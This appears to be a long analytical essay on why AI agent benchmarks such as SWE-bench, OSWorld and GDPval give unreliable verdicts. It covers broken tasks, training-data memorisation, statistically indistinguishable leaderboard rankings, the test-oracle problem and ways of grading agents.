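Faulty tasks limit how high a score can go if models can't pass them. In OpenAI's July 2026 audit, an agent review judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken. A model that passed only the other 531 would score at most 72.6%. The best reported score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so the model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. If it passed 90% of the sound tasks, it also passed 109 broken ones. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, which raises the minimum to 105.

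Weak tests explain part of this. OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests are too weak, which makes it easier to pass than it should be. But this was the main fault in only about 30 of the 200 broken tasks. Even if the model passed all 30 and every sound task, it would still have needed to pass 26 of the remaining 170 to reach its score. The main problem in those was an overly strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading instruction. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault more than twice as often, but they also found more broken tasks overall, so by their count the model needed to pass at least 36 tasks with other main faults.

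Some of these passes may be lucky guesses. A test that requires one function name is unfair, but an agent that follows the project's naming habits will sometimes choose that name. If an agent had a one in four chance of guessing right on each of the 170 tasks, it would pass about 42. Some of the tasks might also be sound, if the surrounding code supplies what seemed to be missing.

SWE-bench Verified shows the same pattern. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the public verdicts on every task as of 30 July 2026. The top ten agents had all failed the same 51 of the 500 tasks, and at least one had passed each of the other 449, or 89.8% of the benchmark. The maximum would be 83.6% if the 82 tasks OpenAI had found faulty were all impossible to pass, so together the agents must have passed at least 31 of those. This is weaker evidence than a single agent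 exceeding 83.6%, because ten agents get ten chances to guess a name.

### Solutions remembered from training

The remaining explanation for how GPT-5.2 passed 31 nearly impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified is that it had memorized the original fixes. The tasks come from public projects, and companies train models on public code, including the versions that contain those fixes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the six months before OpenAI's February audit.

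The task django-14725 did not mention the parameter `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 reasoned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it was editing might be older. It expected the hidden tests to check the new behaviour, so it added the parameter. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1. An engineer who had only the issue and the code would have had to choose an interface without knowing this, and a good choice could still have failed the tests.

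OpenAI also tested whether three models had memorised tasks: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's description, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal details of the task. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. A second judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and then people reviewed those cases.

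All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from a file in Astropy word for word. Gemini received only a task's identifier and produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of an issue about Django's login code and gave the condition the developers had added, which stops the login early if the username or password is missing.

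OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference patch, but the printed patches differ. The developers' version first looks for the username under whatever field name the site uses, then checks whether the username is missing. GPT-5.2's version runs that check first, so it would reject users on a site that passes the username under a different field name. GPT-5.2 had also labelled its patch as approximate. It reproduced the idea and the wording of the condition from memory, but the patch would still have needed some work.

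These examples prove that the models saw some of the tasks in training. They don't show how many points memorization added to scores, because OpenAI didn't publish a count of contaminated tasks, and a model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning might not recall it while working. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete patch. Memorization is therefore a weaker explanation for why agents passed broken tasks there, although the model that scored 80.3% may have been newer than the ones OpenAI tested.

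Liu and colleagues looked for signs that the top ten agents had memorised fixes by checking whether they did better on older pull requests, which have been public for longer. They found no such effect, but this is weak evidence against memorisation. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, so even its newest fixes were public long before the models behind today's leading agents were trained. The same paper cites research in which models shown only the issue named the file with the bug 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on projects they hadn't seen.

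### Agents that the benchmark can't separate

A wrong verdict matters more when agents' scores are close. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) tested whether leading agents' scores differ by more than chance. They used the published results for the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, 61 submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the top ten agents on OSWorld-Verified, seven of which had published per-task results.

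The researchers grouped agents that the benchmark can't tell apart into tiers. They started with the highest-scoring agent and went down the list. Each agent joined the current tier unless it was significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it started a new one. To decide what counted as significant, they repeatedly shuffled the agents' names within each task and recorded the resulting gaps in score. If two agents are equally good, it makes no difference whose name is on which result, so the shuffled gaps show what chance alone can produce. The researchers tested all pairs together, which keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%.

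| Benchmark | Tiers among the top ten | Pairs of neighbours that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | none |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | none |
| OSWorld-Verified | 2 (seven agents tested) | none |

On OSWorld-Verified, two leading agents are clearly ahead of the rest. On the other two benchmarks, the study found no significant difference between any two agents in the top ten. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers in September 2024, but they now span 3.6 points. The test should detect a real difference of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but the largest gap between agents with adjacent ranks is 1.4 points.

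Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler test that counts only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. The two leading agents on SWE-bench Verified each passed 396 tasks, including 18 that the other failed. Agents ranked next to each other in the top thirty typically had different results on 61 tasks, but their total scores differed by only one task. With 61 such tasks, one agent would need to lead by about 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs had a large enough gap. The researchers estimate that the benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks of the same kind to distinguish a typical pair near the top.

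Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, and the boundaries between tiers depend on the rule used to group them. Liu and colleagues divide the top 30 agents into three tiers, or two if they correct for the number of comparisons. Dong, Zhan and Hu place 23 of the 30 in the first tier.

Dong, Zhan and Hu then compared the gaps between scores with the errors in the tests, treating the SWE-ABS verdicts as correct. The strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's passing patches, but the rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%, more variation than chance would produce. The rate varied by about 2 points from agent to agent, while neighbouring scores are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The errors in the tests are therefore larger than the differences people read from the ranking.

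Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't exactly tied. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about eight pairs. Yu and colleagues are right that the reordering of the leaderboard is evidence that the old rankings were unreliable, but most of the new order among neighbours is no more reliable. Better tests also shrank the top tier from 23 agents to five, though nearly all of the 18 that dropped out were still tied with one another.

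These corrections deal only with false passes. Nobody has published false-fail counts for each agent, so Dong, Zhan and Hu simulated false fails at rates from 5% to 25% of failed attempts. No neighbouring pair of agents became distinguishable when the rate was the same for all agents. When the rate varied between agents, a pair became distinguishable in at most 9% of the simulations. The study also depends on SWE-ABS being right, and some of its rejections are disputable.

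### When a ranking survives

If *t* and *f* are the same for every agent, and *t* is larger than *f*, the score rises linearly with the true success rate. Every score may be wrong, but the order of the agents is right, apart from chance. A faulty task that all the agents pass or all fail can't change their order either.

The order can change when the check treats agents differently. Take two invented agents:

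| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Correct work that passes | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong work that passes | 10% | 15% |
| Reported score | 70% | 71% |

Agent A does more correct work, but its designs often fail the hidden tests. Agent B has memorized many of the original fixes, so it more often uses the names that the tests require. Correcting both scores with the average error rates would still leave B ahead, by slightly more than before.

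Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with model judges. The judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to exam questions with known correct answers. On biology questions, one judge's *t* − *f* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, as someone might do to reduce human grading. In one comparison, this put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating *t* − *f* separately for each model and sharing the estimates only if they are similar.

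False passes may be distorting the ranking of leading coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a June 2025 version of TRAE scored 75.2% and Sonar's agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 75.0%. Under Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests, TRAE fell to 58.0% and Sonar's agent to 64.2%. If the new tests are right and the old ones rejected no correct patches, the old tests accepted 41% of TRAE's wrong patches and 30% of Sonar's.

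The ranking was much more stable when Yu and colleagues compared 29 models that all ran in the same simple agent program. The strengthened tests rejected between 21% and 35% of each model's passing patches, yet 17 models kept their place and none moved by more than three. The rank correlation between the old and new orders works out at 0.99, compared with 0.82 for the top 30 agents. Using the same program may have made the models' errors more alike. Their scores were also much further apart, ranging from 8.0% to 74.4%, and a few points of error can't reorder models that are 20 points apart. Several models with similar scores did change places.

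## How far a task statement can settle what counts as correct

Most of the auditors agree that checks are wrong often enough to matter. They disagree about the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. ServiceNow treats the faults as ordinary mistakes that careful people can find and repair. OpenAI blames the source material, because people wrote the issues and pull requests to communicate with each other, not to test anyone. Software testers and philosophers have offered reasons for a more pessimistic view, that nobody can write a statement in advance that settles every case.

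### Mistakes that careful review removes

The abstract of *WebArena Verified* attributes WebArena's unclear goals and brittle checks to "normal benchmark maturation". On this view, a benchmark improves the way other software does, as users report bugs and later releases fix them.

The best evidence for this is that many of the repairs are small. Abrich fixed two AppWorld checks by adding one condition to each, and a sentence naming `get_annotation` in the task statement would make pylint-4551 fair. The faults have also become easier to find. OpenAI argues that models can now search tasks and failed attempts for flaws that previously took too much work to look for at scale.

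Careful review has a less encouraging record so far, since many faulty tasks got into both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro despite it. ServiceNow could fairly reply that these reviews had design flaws that later reviewers can fix. For instance, the 2024 annotators didn't have to grade whether a wrong solution could pass. But anyone could say the same after every disappointing audit, so a better test would be whether independent auditors find fewer faults in each new release. For WebArena Verified, the main evidence is still ServiceNow's own figure from one baseline agent.

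Reviewers may also run out of time. The best model was already passing about 80% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks when OpenAI published its audit. If agents nearly finish a benchmark within a year, it won't have many releases in which to improve.

### Tasks written for the purpose

OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, rather than repair material that contributors wrote for each other. It thinks this would keep the tasks realistic and let people supervise the whole process.

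Such tasks would avoid faults like the one with `get_annotation`. But WebArena and DeepSWE use tasks and checks written specifically for them, and auditors still found many faults in both benchmarks. Two benchmarks from 2026 show in more detail how much care can achieve.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can make software secure. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of security flaw. For each of the 250 tasks, the researchers took an open-source project, planted new flaws in it, and wrote attacks that exploit them. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and the threats it faces, but isn't told what the flaw is, where it is or how many places it affects. A patch passes if it stops the attacks without breaking the project's existing features.

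The researchers checked every task against six requirements and reviewed it by hand. Five of the six would have caught a fault in an older benchmark, and the other one conflicts with how SWE-Bench Pro tried to fix such faults:

| Requirement in CWE-bench | Where another benchmark falls short |
|---|---|
| The instruction reads like a real request | SWE-Bench Pro's lists of exact names and messages |
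| An agent can infer every graded behaviour from the instruction | scikit-learn-14520, which requires the exact words of a warning |
| The check tests behaviour, not the structure of one fix | pylint-4551, which imports `get_annotation` |
| The unmodified project fails and the reference patch passes | τ-bench tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing |
| Original features still work after a correct fix | the Django session task, where a patch broke a function that the grader didn't test |
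| The check rejects memorised solutions | the Django task where GPT-5.2 remembered `edit_only` |

The first two requirements are in tension because real requests are short and leave a lot unsaid. CWE-bench can satisfy both because its standard of correctness lies mostly outside the instruction. A competent engineer knows without being told that a file server shouldn't let a stranger read files outside the shared folder, and that switching off downloads isn't an acceptable repair. Some cases are still doubtful. If the shared folder contains a shortcut to a folder elsewhere on the machine, a patch that refuses to follow shortcuts closes a possible security hole, but it also breaks something that an administrator may have set up deliberately.

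Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested their checks on real attempts. They gave patched projects to panels of language-model judges, which could build the code, run the check and try variations on the attacks. People then reviewed the attempts where the panel and the check disagreed. The check's verdict stood unless the review showed the check was wrong. As a result, the researchers added tests for incomplete repairs and replaced some tests that assumed the reference patch's structure.

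This procedure looks for both false passes and false fails, unlike the audits that started from only passes or only failures. It can't find errors that the panel and the check share, and the judges had seen the reference patch, so they may share some of its author's assumptions. The paper doesn't report how many checks changed, which would have shown how faulty the first drafts were. Outsiders can look for remaining faults because 100 tasks and 4,400 attempts at them are public. They could start with any public tasks among the 20 that none of the 11 agents passed in four attempts each.

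These checks limit what the benchmark can cover. The catalogue has 956 active entries, and 115 of them concern code quality, such as excessive complexity or missing documentation. The researchers leave these out because no attack can confirm that somebody has fixed one. They also leave out nine entries about user interfaces, because these depend on how a person perceives the screen. Automatic grading of CWE-bench is fair partly because the researchers chose tasks that a program can grade, so a high score is little evidence of whether an agent writes code that people can maintain.

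### Twenty-eight defects in one team's own checks

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that arose in building ReviveBench, a benchmark of 23 tasks. In ten of them, the agent has to restore scientific software that no longer runs. In the other 13, it has to build the core of an industrial program, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a written specification and three worked examples. Hidden checks grade the results.

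The researchers logged 28 defects in their own checks, more than one per task on average. Of these, 24 made the checks reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The team at first blamed the model in all but one case.

Some defects came from validating a check against itself. The researchers had run their reference implementations through the checks, as SWE-bench did with its reference patches, and the results agreed. They then solved each case again by the method the specification tells the agent to use. Four of the error limits were tighter than that method could achieve, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would have failed.

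Another defect was underspecification. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference because the reference used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In a task about industrial controllers, three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference. The models were right, and the reference contradicted the specification's worked example.

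Liu, Dai and colleagues now investigate whenever separate attempts agree but differ from the reference. This signal is useful but doesn't show where the fault is, partly because models can share a mistake. In one case four models agreed on an area, but the reference was correct. The program that generated the reference had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it, and the grading program hadn't.

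One false pass came from a fluid simulator task, where a 134-line program that simulated nothing got full marks. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported an error measure of zero, which the check never recomputed. The team had to withdraw an earlier claim that passing this task showed real solving ability. The other false pass came from a circuit task, where the pass mark was 90% of 13 designs, rounded to 12, so a design with a proven error counted as a full success.

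The 24 to 2 split is not a reliable measure of the ratio of unfair checks to lenient ones, because the researchers mostly investigated when a capable model failed, and a pass rarely arouses suspicion. But the list partly supports both ServiceNow and OpenAI. The researchers could repair nearly everything they found, and they found much of it because they controlled the specification, the reference and the check. The list also shows that people who write tasks for the purpose make the same mistakes in their first drafts as everyone else.

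A team that repairs a task by changing only the check can regrade the old attempts, but if it adds information to the specification, it has to rerun every model, because the earlier attempts were at a different task.

### Ambiguity that the code resolves

Even a fair task writer has to decide what to leave out. In its July audit, OpenAI distinguished reasonable ambiguity, which an engineer can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions, from true underspecification, where the tests enforce requirements nobody could reasonably infer.

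In the scikit-learn task, an agent could infer the version numbers in the required warning but not its wording. It is harder to say whether an agent could infer that a warning was needed at all, because the same code might lead one engineer to retire the setting and another to make it work.

So someone has to judge each requirement. OpenAI gave this job to a researcher working with agents and, separately, to engineers it had trained on its categories and on edge cases. None of the 286 flagged tasks had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. Yet OpenAI counts only 249 as broken on the engineers' evidence, so the other 37 were apparently neither clearly broken nor clearly sound.

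What a task statement settles also depends on what the reader knows. A scikit-learn maintainer knows how the project retires a setting, but a Python developer new to the project would have to look it up. GPT-5.2 "inferred" Django's `edit_only` parameter because it remembered a later version of Django. If a "competent reader" can have that memory, the task is fair, which is absurd. But knowledge of Python's conventions is also remembered, and nobody would want to exclude a reader who has it. The criterion should be whether the knowledge is part of the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

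A more direct test than asking reviewers would be to give several engineers only the statement and the code, then see whether their solutions do what the hidden tests check for. If four out of five solutions issue the warning, that requirement is inferable. This would be expensive, since each engineer has to do the task. Using several models would be cheaper, but they have trained on much of the same public code, so they might all remember the same parameter instead of inferring it.

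Removing every ambiguity from a task statement would be a mistake, because working out a project's conventions is part of a developer's job. A sentence that makes a task fairer can also make it easier, as with SWE-Bench Pro's lists of requirements, and the writer often can't tell how large each effect is.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a related difficulty in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). It is often impossible or unreasonably difficult to tell whether a program's output is correct, for example when the program was written to find an unknown answer, though testers usually assume that somebody can tell. Among other things, she suggested writing a second program independently from the same specification and comparing the outputs. ReviveBench's comparison of separate attempts derives from this idea.

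In software testing, an oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect, and the difficulty of finding one is called the test-oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A sound oracle therefore gives no false passes, and a complete one gives no false fails. In terms of the sets introduced at the beginning, *A* lies inside *P* if the oracle is sound, and *P* lies inside *A* if it is complete.

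Both definitions compare the oracle with a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. Barr and colleagues point out that nobody can know this ground truth except in trivial cases, and that an oracle can't in general be both sound and complete. When no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows the unwritten expectations and norms.

The difficulty with most software tests is getting the right answer, but some benchmark tasks have no right answer until somebody decides on one. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann discussed a problem of this kind in *Verifiability* (1945). Suppose we define gold by its colour, its spectrum and the way it reacts with other chemicals, and then somebody finds a substance that passes all these tests but gives off a new sort of radiation. The definition doesn't settle whether the substance is gold, because nobody had thought of such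 a thing when writing it.

Waismann used "open texture" to mean the possibility that a new case will turn up that a concept's rules don't cover, however precise they are. He distinguished this from vagueness, where people already use a word loosely and more precise rules can fix the problem. He was writing about concepts that describe the physical world, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later extended the idea to rules, which are closer to task statements.

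The phrase "successful orders" in WebArena is vague in this sense, and one sentence about refunds and deliveries would fix it. The OSWorld task of changing Chrome's language is closer to open texture. It was supposedly infeasible, but an agent completed it from the terminal. The annotators could have ruled this method in or out with a few words, but only if they had thought of it. More capable agents will find more such methods, so a task statement that was complete enough one year may have gaps the next.

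A benchmark only has to settle the results that agents submit, not every conceivable one. Maintainers could rule on new cases as they arise and regrade stored attempts under each new ruling. That would work for most purposes, but an agent may fail under a rule it had no way of knowing during its attempt. If the maintainers add the rule to the task statement, later agents get a slightly easier task than earlier ones did.

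Some tasks leave almost no room for unforeseen interpretations of what counts as correct. For some of its tasks, ReviveBench checks circuits with a proof that covers every possible input, and no later agent will discover a new sense in which two circuits are equivalent. Questions about what a user would mind, such as whether an agent that queues songs may start playing them, are at the other extreme.

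The audits support the pessimists less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues couldn't decide whether 51 of 77 suspicious patches were correct, but in their matplotlib example, a maintainer could have said in a sentence whether a figure should keep its canvas after loading. Somebody could also have supplied the information about the numeric password that was missing from the issue in django-10973. *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* recommends both better-specified benchmarks and agents that ask users about vague requirements. Open texture is a reason not to expect perfect checks, but it probably accounts for few of the faults that auditors have found so far.

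### Agents that may ask

A human developer who got the scikit-learn issue would write back to ask whether the setting should work or go away. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, gave agents a chance to do that. They started from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o shorten each one, which removed details such as code snippets and error messages. Then they ran agents in three settings:

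- In the full setting, the agent gets the original issue and can't ask anything.
- In the hidden setting, it gets the shortened issue and can't ask anything.
- In the interactive setting, it gets the shortened issue and can question a simulated user, another copy of GPT-4o that has the original.

The simulated user answers only from the original issue, and says it doesn't have the information if the answer isn't there. If asked, it will also tell the agent which files need changing.

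When the prompt required interaction, every model did significantly better than in the hidden setting and significantly worse than in the full setting. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The largest relative gain over the hidden setting was 74%.

Agents were much worse at noticing that they should ask. In a second experiment, they got either the original or the shortened issue, and the prompt encouraged questions to varying degrees:

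| Model | Encouragement | Asked although nothing was missing | Didn't ask although details were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | strong | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | any | 0% | 100% |

These models are old, and newer ones may judge better. The sensitivity to the prompt is still a problem for benchmark designers, because a sentence of encouragement changes the score a great deal. *LHAW* (2026), which also removes information from tasks, including some from SWE-Bench Pro, tells agents that the task may be missing critical information, so they don't have to suspect a gap on their own but still have to decide whether to ask.

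Asking more clarifying questions doesn't always help an agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but Qwen learned only slightly more. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only for what they couldn't find there, which in practice separates reasonable ambiguity from true underspecification. *Asking What Matters* (2026) introduces a model trained to ask relevant questions that a user can answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. In the same study, performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because extra questions bring irrelevant answers into the agent's context.

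Clarifying questions would not have fixed the scikit-learn task. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* knows only the original issue, which doesn't mention the maintainers' decision to give a warning. An agent that asked the right question would learn that the user doesn't have the information, and would still fail the hidden test. These experiments measure how well agents recover details that someone deliberately removed, so they don't show that questions would fix tasks whose original statement was incomplete.

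To repair those, the simulated user would need to know the decisions behind the reference patch, so that it could say that the maintainers want a warning and give the exact text. But an agent could also get the whole design from such a user by asking enough questions. Something similar already happens with file locations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the issues for which it had obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others. The two groups of issues may have differed in other ways, but finding the right file is normally part of the work. A benchmark would need rules about what the user may reveal, and writing them would again require deciding which design choices belong to the task.

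If agents can ask questions, the verdict also depends on their conversation with a simulated user. Two agents might ask about the same thing in different words and get different answers, so somebody would have to audit the simulated user as well as the check. The benchmark must also decide how to grade an agent that guessed sensibly instead of asking. If the user wanted something else, an employer might say that the mistake takes ten minutes to correct, or that the agent should have checked first. The answer depends on how serious the mistake is, which a hidden test can't take into account.

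Still, letting agents ask questions lets a task statement stay as short as a real request without making the task unfair, which rewriting the statement cannot do. The score then measures how well an agent asks questions, which SWE-bench does not test, as well as how well it writes code.

### People as graders

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (2025) uses human graders instead of a predetermined check. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task might require a legal brief, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. Graders from the relevant occupation compare the model's result with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide whether one is better or they are equally good. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

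When professionals grade results by comparing them, nobody has to list the acceptable results in advance, so a good solution that the task's author never imagined can still win. Of the alternatives, this method deals most completely with open texture, and it allows tasks with no single correct result. It is expensive because people in the relevant profession must make new comparisons for every new model. A rerun with different graders may give a different score.

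Unlike a resolve rate, a score from such comparisons shows how often professionals liked the agent's work at least as much as a colleague's. A correct but plain report can lose to a better-looking one with a small error. If the agent and the colleague misread the request in the same way, the agent can win the comparison without having done what the user wanted.

The task statement affects results even when humans do the grading. When OpenAI cut context from some of the prompts, such as where to find data in the supplied files, GPT-5 did worse. The main evaluation gives models a fairly complete request, one attempt and no chance to ask questions, which makes it less like the jobs it draws on.

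Experts also disagree about what counts as correct. In GDPval, two human graders reached the same judgement about 71% of the time. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written pull requests that their own projects had already merged. Barr and colleagues mention that a human oracle could be considered sound and complete, but only if correctness is defined as whatever that person judges it to be. Under that definition, two people who disagree apply different standards of correctness.

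Agreement can be higher if somebody writes the criteria down, as Akkil and colleagues did for their web tasks, but the writer must then foresee cases again. OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval for researchers who can't hire professionals, and it agreed with the human experts about 66% of the time. Anyone who uses it is again grading a written task automatically, by a standard on which the experts themselves often differ.
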